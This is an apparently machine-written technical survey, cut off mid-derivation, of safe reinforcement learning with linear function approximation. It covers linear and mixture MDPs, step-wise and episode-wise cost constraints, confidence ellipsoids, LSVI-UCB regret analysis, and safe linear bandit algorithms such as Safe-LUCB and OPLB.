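# Safe reinforcement learning with linear function approximation: regret and safety guarantees in finite-horizon MDPs

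## What is being learned, and what counts as safe?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program takes an action, observes the result and a reward, and gradually learns which actions earn more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second quantity, a cost, and a limit that the cost must not exceed. A self-driving car earns reward for arriving quickly but has to stay within traffic safety standards. A power grid should run cheaply but must not black out. The difficult case is when the program does not know the costs beforehand and has to learn what is safe from noisy measurements, which it can only get by acting.

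Most early guarantees covered problems small enough to list every state in a table. Real problems have far too many states for that, so theorists assume some structure. The simplest useful assumption is that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear functions of a known list of $d$ features. Under that assumption, theorists can bound how much reward an algorithm loses while it learns and by how much it breaks the limit, and these bounds depend on $d$ rather than on the number of states. The proofs build on work on the linear bandit, an easier problem in which every episode lasts a single step, so no action affects what happens later.

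In this report, safety always means keeping a cost at or below a limit. Some papers instead require a utility to stay above a threshold, so their results need translating into costs.

### The decision problem

In a finite-horizon Markov decision process (MDP), a learner acts for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, or $T = KH$ steps in total. At step $h$, the learner observes a state $s$ and picks an action $a$. It then receives a reward $r_h(s,a)$ and incurs a cost $c_h(s,a)$, both between 0 and 1. The environment draws the next state from a probability distribution $P_h(\cdot \mid s,a)$, which is "Markov" because it depends on the history only through the current state and action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021), the learner does not initially know $P$, $r$ or $c$. It observes the reward of each action it takes, and the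 cost with random noise added.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for every state and step. Its value function $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from step $h$ to the end of the episode, starting in state $s$. The action-value function $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the same thing with the action at step $h$ fixed to $a$ and the policy followed afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the two together:

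$$Q_h^\pi(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_h(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[V_{h+1}^\pi(s')\big], \qquad V_{H+1}^\pi = 0.$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. Someone who knew $P$ and $r$ could therefore solve an unconstrained problem by working backward from the last step, where the best action is the one with the highest reward. At each earlier step $h$, the equation gives $Q_h$ from the values at step $h+1$, and the best action is the one that maximises $Q_h$.

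The learner does not know $P$ and $r$, so it loses reward while it finds out. Regret measures the loss:

$$R_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big( V_1^{*}(s_1^k) - V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1^k) \Big),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy used in episode $k$, $s_1^k$ is the state in which that episode starts, and $V^*$ is the value of the best policy that satisfies the safety constraint. An episode can never pay more than $H$, so, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, any algorithm at all achieves a regret of $HK$. A bound carries information only if it grows more slowly than $K$. The usual target is $\sqrt{K}$, which means that the average loss per episode halves whenever the number of episodes quadruples.

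### Two linear models

In a linear MDP there is a known feature map $\phi$ that turns each state-action pair into a vector of $d$ numbers, and everything else is linear in that vector:

$$P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \mu_h(s') \rangle, \quad r_h(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \theta_h \rangle, \quad c_h(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \gamma_h \rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product (multiply matching coordinates and add the results). The learner knows $\phi$ but not $\mu_h$, $\theta_h$ or $\gamma_h$. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studies the version without costs, and most of the safe algorithms build on it. Amani and colleagues added the cost term.

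Any problem with finitely many states and actions can be written this way. For example, a drone with two states, "charged" and "low", and two actions, "fly" and "recharge", has four state-action pairs. We can set $d = 4$ and give each pair its own coordinate, so that $\phi(\text{charged}, \text{fly}) = (1,0,0,0)$, $\phi(\text{charged}, \text{recharge}) = (0,1,0,0)$, and so on. If flying a charged drone leaves it low with probability 0.3, then the first coordinate of $\mu(\text{low})$ is 0.3. These one-hot features represent the tabular problem exactly, but they have no advantage over the table, because $d$ equals the number of state-action pairs and the learner can't use what it learns about one pair to predict the others.

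The linear model helps when state-action pairs share features. Suppose every feature vector consists of non-negative weights that add up to one. Then each action is a blend of $d$ basic behaviours, each with its own unknown distribution over next states. An action with $\phi = (0.7, 0.3)$ acts like the first behaviour 70% of the time and the second 30%. A learner that has observed a few blends can predict the rest, including actions in states it has never visited.

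The model is convenient because the action-value function of every policy is linear in $\phi$. Substituting the linear formulas into the Bellman equation gives $Q_h^\pi(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), w_h^\pi \rangle$ with $w_h^\pi = \theta_h + \int V_{h+1}^\pi(s')\, d\mu_h(s')$, so learning the function means estimating $d$ numbers per step.

Jin and colleagues concede that the assumption is strong, but they also show that it is hard to avoid. Under mild conditions, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation turns linear functions into linear functions for every policy only if the transitions are linear in $\phi$. They also prove that if the true model is within $\zeta$ of a linear one, their algorithm's regret grows by a term of order $\zeta dHT$, up to logarithms. This term is small when $\zeta$ is small, but it is proportional to $T$, so it never averages out. The theorem covers only lost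 reward and doesn't guarantee that the algorithm stays within a cost limit.

The other common model is the linear mixture MDP. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, write it as

$$P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \langle \mu_h, \phi(s,a,s') \rangle,$$

where the known feature map now takes the next state as an input as well, and $\mu_h$ is a plain vector of $d$ unknown numbers. Think of a drone operator who has two trusted simulators, one for calm air and one for wind, and who does not know in what proportion the real weather mixes them. In the linear MDP the learner knows the proportions and has to find out about the ingredients. In the mixture model it knows the ingredients and has to find the proportions.

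A linear mixture MDP has only $d$ unknown parameters per step, while the $\mu_h(\cdot)$ of a linear MDP is a function over all states and may have infinitely many degrees of freedom. But an algorithm that uses the mixture model has to sum $\phi(s,a,s')V(s')$ over all possible next states. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) notes that this can be computationally demanding or even intractable. Algorithms for linear MDPs need only the next states they have observed.

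Shi and colleagues also justify choosing the mixture model by arguing that any state in a linear MDP can eventually be reached from any other, so no algorithm could avoid unsafe states. This is not true of all linear MDPs, because one-hot features turn every tabular problem into a linear MDP, including problems where some states are unreachable from others. The mixture model may still be the better choice for their purpose for other reasons.

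### What "safe" can mean

Papers in this field use "safe" for guarantees of very different strength. A drone example illustrates the differences, from the strictest guarantee to the loosest. Suppose a flight has $H = 4$ steps, the cost of a step is the energy it draws, and the battery holds 2 units.

The step-wise constraint applies to every single action:

$$c_h(s_h^k, a_h^k) \le \tau \quad \text{for every step } h \text{ and every episode } k.$$

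Papers often call this an instantaneous hard constraint. With $\tau = 0.5$, the drone may never draw more than 0.5 units in one step. A flight that draws 0.8 to climb and then 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 breaks the constraint at its first step. Because costs are noisy, no learner can guarantee safety with certainty. The standard guarantee is zero violation, which means that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner never breaks the constraint during learning, including in the first episode. The learner can only meet this guarantee if it is given a safe choice to start from.

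As long as every state has at least one safe action, the step-wise constraint gives an ordinary MDP in which each state has its own set of permitted actions, as Amani and colleagues observe. The Bellman recursion still works, with the maximum taken over that set, but the learner does not know which actions are in it. Shi and colleagues use a stronger version of the constraint, with a cost $c_h(s,a,s')$ on the whole transition, so that the limit can also forbid landing in a bad state.

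Amani and colleagues also treat a softer, step-wise constraint for randomised policies, which only the expected cost has to meet:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_k(\cdot \mid s_h^k)}\big[c_h(s_h^k, a)\big] \le \tau.$$

A drone that tosses a coin between a climb costing 0.8 and a glide costing 0.2 has an expected cost of 0.5 and meets the safety limit, even though it incurs a cost of 0.8 on half of its flights. The expectation is taken only over the policy's random choice of action. The limit on expected cost must hold in every state the drone visits, so a low-cost step later in the flight cannot make up for exceeding the limit now.

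The episode-wise constraint allows just that. It limits the expected total cost of the policy used in each episode:

$$V_{c,1}^{\pi_k}(s_1) \le b \quad \text{for every episode } k,$$

where $V_c^\pi$ is the value function with costs in place of rewards. An MDP with a limit of this kind is called a constrained MDP, or CMDP. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, motivate it with the drone: a burst of high power is tolerable, an empty battery is not. (They write the constraint in utilities, with an expected total of at least $b$. Setting cost equal to one minus utility turns this into an expected total cost of at most $H - b$.) With a limit of 2, the flight that drew 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 is fine, since it used 1.9 units.

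The drone example makes this definition look a little safer than it is, because the limit applies to the *expected* total, which averages over randomness in the environment too. Suppose a flight uses 1.5 units of power in calm weather and 2.5 in wind, and each is equally likely. The policy's expected total is 2, which satisfies the constraint, but half of its flights would run out of power before the end. An operator who must avoid an empty battery would have to set the limit well below the battery's capacity or ask for a different kind of guarantee.

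Every policy that satisfies a step-wise limit $\tau$ also satisfies an episode-wise limit of $H\tau$, and in that sense the step-wise notion is stricter. Kitamura and colleagues call it "a special subclass" of episode-wise safety. Even so, an algorithm for episode-wise limits can't necessarily handle step-wise ones, and the two have needed separate algorithms. One could try to encode a step-wise limit as an episode-wise one by assigning a cost of 1 to every unsafe action and 0 to the rest, and requiring an expected total of zero. But that new cost is generally not linear in the features. Also, no policy could have an expected total strictly below zero, and the algorithm of Kitamura and colleagues needs to start from a policy that is strictly below the limit.

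The remaining notions let the learner break the episode-wise limit and add up by how much. Hard violation counts only the excess:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[ V_{c,1}^{\pi_k}(s_1) - b \big]_+ , \qquad [x]_+ = \max\{0, x\}.$$

Cancelling violation is the same sum without the $[\,\cdot\,]_+$, so episodes below the limit offset episodes above it. Suppose the drone's expected consumption alternates between 2.1 and 1.9 units, which is 0.1 over the limit and 0.1 under it. After any even number $K$ of episodes, the cancelling violation is zero, even though half of the policies were unsafe. The hard violation is $0.05K$, or 500 units after 10,000 episodes.

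Yu, Wei and Lee (2026) state in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* that a bound on hard violation is also a bound on cancelling violation, but that the converse generally fails. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) write in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that they do not consider cancellation safe in practical applications. A bound on cancelling violation is still useful if, after the $K$ episodes, we draw one of the $K$ policies at random and run it. The expected cost of this mixture is the average over all episodes, so a small cancelling violation makes the mixture nearly safe. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) note in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that such bounds give safety for the final mixture policy but not during learning.

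A bound of order $\sqrt{K}$ on hard violation rules out the alternating drone, because its violation of $0.05K$ eventually exceeds any multiple of $\sqrt{K}$. But with $K = 10{,}000$, a hard violation of $\sqrt{K} = 100$ still allows the drone to exceed its limit by 0.1 in a thousand episodes.

Regret also depends on the safety notion, because its benchmark $V^*$ is the value of the best policy that satisfies the constraint. A stricter constraint can lower this benchmark, so equal regret under a step-wise and an episode-wise limit does not mean equal reward. A learner that breaks the limit can earn more than the best safe policy, which makes its regret negative in those episodes, so a regret bound for an algorithm that allows violations means little without a violation bound.

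### Estimating a linear function from noisy data

Every algorithm in this literature uses regularised least squares and builds a confidence set around the estimate. Its simplest use is estimating costs.

Fix a step $h$. In earlier episodes the learner chose actions with feature vectors $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_{k-1}$ and measured costs $z_i = \langle \phi_i, \gamma \rangle + \varepsilon_i$, where $\gamma$ is the unknown cost vector and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with mean zero. It computes

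$$\Lambda_k = \lambda I + \sum_{i<k} \phi_i \phi_i^\top, \qquad \hat\gamma_k = \Lambda_k^{-1} \sum_{i<k} \phi_i z_i .$$

The vector $\hat\gamma_k$ minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty $\lambda\|\gamma\|^2$, which keeps the solution well defined when there is little data. The matrix $\Lambda_k$ records how often the learner has explored each direction in feature space.

The true vector then lies, with high probability, in the confidence ellipsoid

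$$\big\{ \nu : \|\nu - \hat\gamma_k\|_{\Lambda_k} \le \beta \big\}, \qquad \|x\|_{\Lambda} = \sqrt{x^\top \Lambda x},$$

which is narrow in well-explored directions and wide in neglected ones. The radius $\beta$ comes from a theorem of Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), which Jin and colleagues restate. If the noise has scale $\sigma$ (in technical terms, if it is $\sigma$-subGaussian), then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $k$ at once,

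$$\Big\| \sum_{i<k} \phi_i \varepsilon_i \Big\|_{\Lambda_k^{-1}}^2 \le 2\sigma^2 \log \frac{\det(\Lambda_k)^{1/2} \det(\lambda I)^{-1/2}}{\delta}.$$

If feature vectors have length at most one, the logarithm of the ratio of determinants is at most $d \log(1 + k/\lambda)$. Adding the bias from the penalty, which is at most $\sqrt{\lambda}\,\|\gamma\|$, gives a radius of order $\sigma\sqrt{d \log(k/\delta)} + \sqrt{\lambda d}$. Amani and colleagues use a set of this form for the unknown cost, after removing the one direction in which their known safe action already determines the cost.

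For decisions, what matters is the error in a predicted cost. If $\gamma$ is in the ellipsoid, then for any feature vector $\phi$

$$\big| \langle \phi, \hat\gamma_k \rangle - \langle \phi, \gamma \rangle \big| \le \beta \, \|\phi\|_{\Lambda_k^{-1}} .$$

Jin and colleagues interpret $1/\|\phi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}^2$ as the effective number of samples in the direction $\phi$. With one-hot features, this number is $\lambda + n$ for an action that the learner has tried $n$ times in a given state. The error bound is then $\beta/\sqrt{\lambda + n}$, which falls to $\beta/10$ after 99 tries if $\lambda = 1$. An algorithm can explore by adding this error bound to its estimate of the reward, which is called optimism. To stay safe, it adds the bound to its estimate of the cost, which is called pessimism, and takes only actions for which the sum is below the limit.

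One more fact turns these widths into regret bounds. The elliptical potential lemma says that the widths cannot stay large for long. For feature vectors of length at most one and $\lambda \ge 1$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \|\phi_i\|_{\Lambda_i^{-1}}^2 \le 2 \log \frac{\det(\Lambda_{k+1})}{\det(\lambda I)} \le 2d \log\Big(1 + \frac{k}{\lambda}\Big),$$

where $\Lambda_i$ contains only the data from before round $i$. The proof is short. Adding $\phi_i\phi_i^\top$ to the matrix multiplies its determinant by exactly $1 + \|\phi_i\|_{\Lambda_i^{-1}}^2$. Every surprising feature vector therefore inflates the determinant, and the determinant can only grow so far. The inequality $x \le 2\log(1+x)$, valid for $x$ between 0 and 1, does the rest. In one dimension, with $\phi_i = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the terms are $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots$, and after 10,000 rounds they add up to about 9.8, against a bound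 of about 18.4.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the unsquared widths sum to at most $\sqrt{2dk\log(1+k/\lambda)}$. A learner that loses at most a constant times the width in each round therefore has regret of order $\sqrt{k}$. The square root in nearly every bound in the field comes from this argument.

### LSVI-UCB, the algorithm underneath

Most safe methods for linear MDPs modify LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds), which has no safety constraint. Jin and colleagues introduced it in 2019 as the first algorithm for linear MDPs with both running time and regret polynomial in the problem's parameters, without a simulator or extra assumptions. Before playing each episode, it makes a backward pass over the steps.

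The backward pass begins with $Q_{H+1} = 0$. For $h = H, H-1, \dots, 1$, the algorithm takes every earlier visit to step $h$, say to state $s_h^i$ with action $a_h^i$, and forms the target

$$y_i = r_h(s_h^i, a_h^i) + \max_a Q_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^i, a),$$

the reward it received plus its current estimate of what the next state is worth. It fits these targets to the features by regularised least squares, which gives a weight vector $w_h$. Then it adds the bonus:

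$$Q_h(s,a) = \min\Big\{ \langle w_h, \phi(s,a) \rangle + \beta \|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}},\; H \Big\}.$$

The cap is $H$ because no policy can collect more than $H$. During the episode, the algorithm greedily takes the action with the largest $Q_h$ in each state. It explores deliberately only through the bonus. A rarely tried action has a large bonus, so the greedy rule picks it, and the bonus shrinks after enough tries.

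The regression is sound because the linear structure makes the expected value of $r_h(s,a) + V(s')$ exactly linear in $\phi(s,a)$ for any *fixed* function $V$. The algorithm only learns the expected next-state values of the functions it needs, not the transition probabilities themselves, which it could not learn from finitely many samples if the state space is infinite.

The 2011 theorem would be enough if the function $V_{h+1}(s) = \max_a Q_{h+1}(s,a)$ in the regression targets were fixed. But the algorithm computed this function from the later steps of the same past episodes, and those steps started from the states $s_{h+1}^i$ at which the regression evaluates it. Given the data, the difference between $V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^i)$ and its expectation therefore no longer has mean zero, and the theorem does not apply.

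Jin and colleagues get around it by proving the error bound for every value function that the algorithm could ever produce, all at once. There are infinitely many of these, so the proof picks a finite set of functions such that each possible one lies within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of some member of the set. The number of functions needed is the covering number $\mathcal{N}_\varepsilon$, and the price of covering them all is a term $\log \mathcal{N}_\varepsilon$ in the squared error. A function in this class has two main ingredients, a weight vector with $d$ entries and the matrix in the bonus with $d^2$ entries, and accordingly

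$$\log \mathcal{N}_\varepsilon \le d \log\Big(1 + \frac{4L}{\varepsilon}\Big) + d^2 \log\Big(1 + \frac{8\sqrt{d}B^2}{\lambda\varepsilon^2}\Big),$$

where $L$ and $B$ bound the size of the weights and of $\beta$. The matrix dominates. It forces the radius up to $\beta$ of order $dH$, where a single fixed function would have needed only $\sqrt{d}\,H$.

Immediate costs avoid this problem because the noise in a measured cost does not depend on any value function. The smaller radius of order $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ is therefore enough to decide whether an action is safe now. Expected *total* costs are value functions, so the problem remains for them. The covering argument also assumes that the maximum over actions is taken over the same set for every function in the class. This assumption fails when the learner is restricted to its estimated safe actions.

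The regret bound follows in a few lines. With high probability the bonus makes $Q_h$ at least as large as the true optimal value everywhere, so the regret of an episode is at most the gap between what the algorithm expected to earn and what its policy is really worth. Unrolling the Bellman equation along the episode shows that this gap is at most the sum of $2\beta\|\phi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$ over the $H$ steps, plus random fluctuations that total no more than order $H\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms. The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of widths over all episodes by about $H\sqrt{dK}$. Multiplying by $\beta \approx dH$ gives

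$$R_K = \tilde{O}\big(\sqrt{d^3H^4K}\big) = \tilde{O}\big(\sqrt{d^3H^3T}\big),$$

where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms. The two forms are equal because $T = KH$, and papers use both, which makes careless comparisons easy to get wrong by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. Jin and colleagues note that a naive adaptation of bandit algorithms would instead give regret exponential in $H$.

In a tabular problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* confirms is achievable up to logarithmic factors. LSVI-UCB with one-hot features has $d = SA$, and its regret bound is worse by a factor of $SA\sqrt{H}$, so it is a poor choice for tabular problems. Its bound is useful when $d$ is small and there are very many states and actions.

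### What is possible without constraints

Jin and colleagues left open whether $d^{3/2}$ was the right dependence on dimension. It was not. He and colleagues cite a lower bound of order $d\sqrt{H^3K}$, due to Zhou and co-workers in 2021, which leaves LSVI-UCB a factor of $\sqrt{dH}$ away from the best possible. Their own algorithm, LSVI-UCB++, closes the gap with regret

$$\tilde{O}\big(d\sqrt{H^3K} + d^7H^8\big).$$

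LSVI-UCB++ removes a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ from the regret bound by weighting the regression so that past visits with less random outcomes count for more. To remove a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, the analysis splits the estimated value function into the optimal value function and a remainder. The optimal value function is fixed and does not depend on the data, so it needs no covering argument. The remainder does need one, but it shrinks as the estimates improve. The analysis also requires estimates that never increase, which the algorithm ensures by taking the minimum of the old and new ones. Doing this in every episode would make the class of functions far too rich, so LSVI-UCB++ recomputes its values only when the determinant of a data matrix has doubled, which happens about $dH\log K$ times. This also reduces the computing time by a factor of order $K$.

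The leading term of this regret bound, $d\sqrt{H^3K}$, is optimal up to logarithmic factors, but the bound as a whole is nearly optimal only asymptotically in $K$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the leading term exceeds the other term, $d^7H^8$, only when $K > d^{12}H^{13}$. With $d = H = 10$, that threshold is $10^{25}$ episodes, and the plain LSVI-UCB bound is smaller than this one until about $10^{23}$ episodes.

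These proofs are easy to get wrong. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Hu and colleagues (2022) had earlier claimed the optimal rate for an algorithm called LSVI-UCB$^+$. Two other groups, including He and colleagues, found an error in how the algorithm constructed its value functions that invalidated the theorem. Hu and colleagues acknowledged the error and fixed it by adopting the rare updates of LSVI-UCB++, and the corrected version reaches the optimal rate.

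Better rates are possible on easier problems. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) analyzes the original LSVI-UCB, assuming that in every state the best action beats every suboptimal one by at least a fixed amount $\text{gap}_{\min}$. The expected regret is then of order $d^3H^5\log(T)/\text{gap}_{\min}$, up to further logarithmic factors, which grows far more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. No algorithm can get below order $dH/\text{gap}_{\min}$ on all such problems. Another line of work seeks regret bounds that hardly depend on episode length, and *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extends it to linear MDPs.

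## How do safe linear bandits keep every action within an unknown limit?

In a linear bandit, each episode is a single round, so $H = 1$ and $T = K$. In round $t$, the learner picks an action $x_t$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$ of $d$-dimensional vectors. It then observes a noisy reward with mean $\langle x_t, \theta \rangle$ and a noisy cost with mean $\langle x_t, \gamma \rangle$. Both $\theta$ and $\gamma$ are unknown, and the learner must keep $\langle x_t, \gamma \rangle \le \tau$ in every round.

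Almost every algorithm here is pessimistic and takes only actions whose estimated cost plus its error bound is at most $\tau$. These actions form the estimated safe set, and they are all safe whenever the confidence ellipsoid contains the true $\gamma$. Proving safety is therefore easier than proving that the set grows quickly enough, and in the right directions, for regret to stay near $\sqrt{T}$.

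### A safe set that grows

Suppose a doctor blends an established drug with a new one. A blend with a share $\alpha$ of the new drug has the feature vector $(1-\alpha, \alpha)$. The doctor knows that the established drug alone, $(1,0)$, has a side-effect cost of 0.2, and the limit is 0.5. The new drug's true cost is 0.8, which the doctor doesn't know. A blend therefore costs

$$0.2(1-\alpha) + 0.8\alpha = 0.2 + 0.6\alpha .$$

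The new drug works better, so the doctor wants as much of it as possible, and the best safe share is $\alpha = 0.5$.

Now suppose the doctor's estimate of the new drug's cost happens to be exactly right but has an uncertainty of $w$. The pessimistic cost of a blend is $0.2(1-\alpha) + (0.8 + w)\alpha$, and keeping it at or below 0.5 requires

$$\alpha \le \frac{0.3}{0.6 + w}.$$

The largest allowed share is about 0.12 at $w = 2$ and 0.375 at $w = 0.2$. It rises toward 0.5 as the uncertainty approaches zero.

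A blend with a small share of the new drug gives very little information about it. After the doctor tries shares $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$, the uncertainty is $w = \beta / \sqrt{\lambda + \sum_i \alpha_i^2}$. Take $\beta = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, so $w$ starts at 2. A share of 0.12 adds about 0.014 to the sum, while a share of 0.5 adds 0.25. If the estimate stays correct and the doctor always uses the largest allowed share, $w$ takes about 1,080 rounds to fall to 0.2. It would take about 400 rounds if the doctor could use a share of 0.5 from the start.

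In this calculation only the new drug's cost is uncertain. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) applies the same idea to every action, splitting it into a part along the safe action's vector and a perpendicular remainder. The safe action's known cost determines the cost of the first part, so the learner has to estimate only the remainder's cost. The safe action has no remainder, so its pessimistic cost equals its true cost and it always stays in the estimated safe set.

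### Why the learner needs a known safe action

Before the first round, the learner has no data. Suppose there are two possible cost vectors, and the only safe action under one is unsafe under the other. Any rule for choosing the first action, even a random one, then breaks the limit with probability at least one half under one of the two vectors, so no algorithm can guarantee zero violation with a small $\delta$. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore call a known safe action "absolutely necessary". *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) makes the same point about a much wider class of problems, where the learner needs an initial set of actions that are safe under every constraint that could be the true one.

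The learner can identify a safe action without relying on experience if it knows that $\|\gamma\| \le S$. Every action of length at most $\tau/S$ is then safe, because its cost can't exceed $\tau$. This only helps if the action set contains such short vectors, which often represent doing very little.

The safe action's cost also needs to be strictly below the limit. Suppose the established drug instead costs exactly 0.5 and the new drug costs 0.3, so every blend is safe. The pessimistic test becomes $\alpha(w - 0.2) \le 0$. If $w$ starts above 0.2, this forces $\alpha = 0$, and $w$ cannot shrink while $\alpha = 0$, so the doctor prescribes the established drug forever. The distance from the safe action's cost $c_0$ to the limit is the safety gap, $\Delta = \tau - c_0$, which appears in the denominator of most of the regret bounds below.

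Besides a safe action with a positive gap, the learner needs a way to move gradually away from that action. In the classical multi-armed bandit, the actions are unrelated, so playing the safe one gives no information about the others. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that a learner that explores in this setting can't guarantee that every action stays within the limit. They assume that the action set is star-convex around the safe action, meaning that it contains the line segment from the safe action to each other action. For example, the blends of two drugs form such a segment.

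If the limit applies only to the expected cost of a randomised choice, a learner can explore safely even when its options are discrete. Suppose costs never exceed 1, the limit is 0.5, and a known safe option has cost 0.2. The learner can try an unknown option with probability 0.375 and take the safe one otherwise, because the expected cost is then at most $0.625 \times 0.2 + 0.375 \times 1 = 0.5$.

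Some algorithms start without a known safe action and accept early violations. Liu, Shi and Li (2021), in *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints*, guarantee zero violation after an initial period whose length does not depend on $T$. Their constraint applies to the running total of costs, so later costs below the limit can offset earlier ones above it. That may be acceptable for a budget, but not for a patient who received an unsafe dose in the first week.

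### Safe-LUCB: explore first

The simplest plan, applying the usual optimistic rule inside the estimated safe set, can get stuck on a suboptimal action. Suppose the established drug has a reward of 0.2 and the new drug a reward of 1, so the best safe blend earns 0.6. Add a third drug that the doctor already understands well, and whose best safe blend earns 0.55. If $w = 2$ for both the reward and the cost of the new drug, the doctor may use only about a 0.12 share of it. The optimistic reward of that blend is about 0.52, so the doctor picks the third drug. That choice gives no information about the new drug, so the doctor repeats it every round. Each round earns 0.05 less than the best safe blend, and regret grows in proportion to $T$. A larger $w$ doesn't help, because it shrinks the allowed share as fast as it raises the bonus.

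Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, deal with this by exploring before they optimise. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, has two phases:

1. For $T'$ rounds it picks actions at random from a small set that is safe under every parameter vector of length at most $S$.
2. For the remaining rounds it computes the estimated safe set and plays the action in it that looks best under the most favourable parameter vector in the confidence ellipsoid.

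Random actions cover all directions, so the first phase reduces the uncertainty about every action, including the best one, to order $1/\sqrt{T'}$. The second phase then begins with an estimated safe set that is close to the true one everywhere.

The setting differs slightly from the one above. Rewards and costs depend on the same unknown vector through a known matrix. The learner never observes the cost, so it has to infer from the rewards which actions are safe. Amani and co-authors write the rewards as losses to minimise. The action set is convex and contains the origin in its interior. The origin has zero cost, so it serves as the safe action.

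The algorithm's regret depends on the slack of the best safe action $x^*$, which is the distance from its cost to the limit. Amani and colleagues call this the safety gap, a name that later papers use for the slack of the *known* safe action. If $x^*$ has positive slack and the learner knows how much, a first phase of order $\log T$ rounds is long enough to ensure that $x^*$ is in the estimated safe set throughout the second phase. The second phase then behaves like an ordinary optimistic bandit algorithm, and total regret is $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{T})$.

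If the slack is zero or unknown, the proof gives $\tilde{O}(T^{2/3})$. An action that costs exactly $\tau$ fails the pessimistic test as long as any uncertainty about it remains. The learner has to settle for something slightly more cautious, at a loss of order $1/\sqrt{T'}$ per round. The total is of order

$$T' + \frac{T}{\sqrt{T'}},$$

and the two terms balance at $T' = T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, this means a regret of 10,000 instead of 1,000.

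The slower $T^{2/3}$ bound matters most, because the $\sqrt{T}$ guarantee covers only problems whose best action would be the same without the limit. That guarantee requires the best safe action to have slack. Suppose it does, the action set is convex, and some unsafe action has a higher reward. Then a small step from the best safe action towards the unsafe one would stay within the limit and increase the reward, which contradicts the safe action being the best. The doctor's best blend has a safety cost of exactly 0.5, which leaves no slack, so the $T^{2/3}$ bound applies.

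Amani and colleagues also tried a variant that estimates the slack as it runs and stops exploring once it has explored enough. In simulations it did better than the version that assumes zero slack, but they did not prove a better bound for it. They left open whether the $T^{2/3}$ bound could be improved.

*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) achieves $\sqrt{T}\log T$ expected regret with a similar mixture of forced exploration and exploitation. Its safety condition is a floor on expected reward, which suits a clinical trial where no patient should do much worse than on the standard treatment. The learner knows a baseline action whose expected reward is at least $b_0$, and must keep expected reward above a floor $b < b_0$. It explores by blending random actions with the safest action it has found so far, and plays the action with the highest estimated reward only when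 a pessimistic estimate of that reward is above the floor. A reward floor avoids the difficult case in Safe-LUCB because the best action's expected reward is at least as high as the baseline's, which puts it above the floor by a margin of at least $b_0 - b$ that the learner knows in advance.

Recent work extends reward floors to multiple learners and multiple tasks. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), learners in a network share their estimates. Each chooses optimistically among the actions that are certain to earn at least a fixed fraction of the baseline reward, and takes a conservative action if there are none. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the same kind of per-round floor to many related tasks at once. Neither setting includes a cost that conflicts with the reward.

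### OPLB: a larger bonus for a smaller set

Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, removed the separate exploration phase. Their algorithm, OPLB (optimistic-pessimistic linear bandit), multiplies the reward bonus by a factor $\kappa > 1$ and leaves the cost bonus alone. In each round it maximises

$$\langle x, \hat\theta_t \rangle + \kappa\,\beta_t \|x\|_{\Lambda_t^{-1}}$$

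over the estimated safe set. In the example with three drugs, the ordinary bonus gave the new drug's blend an optimistic reward of 0.52, which lost to 0.55. A larger $\kappa$ raises that figure, and the doctor tries the new drug.

The proof shows how large $\kappa$ has to be. Suppose the best safe action $x^*$ is outside the estimated safe set, and let $u$ be the uncertainty about its cost. The true cost is at most $\tau$, so the pessimistic cost is at most $\tau + 2u$. Now mix $x^*$ with the safe action $x_0$, giving $x^*$ the largest weight $\eta$ for which the mixture passes the pessimistic test. The pessimistic cost changes linearly along the segment from $c_0$ upwards, which gives

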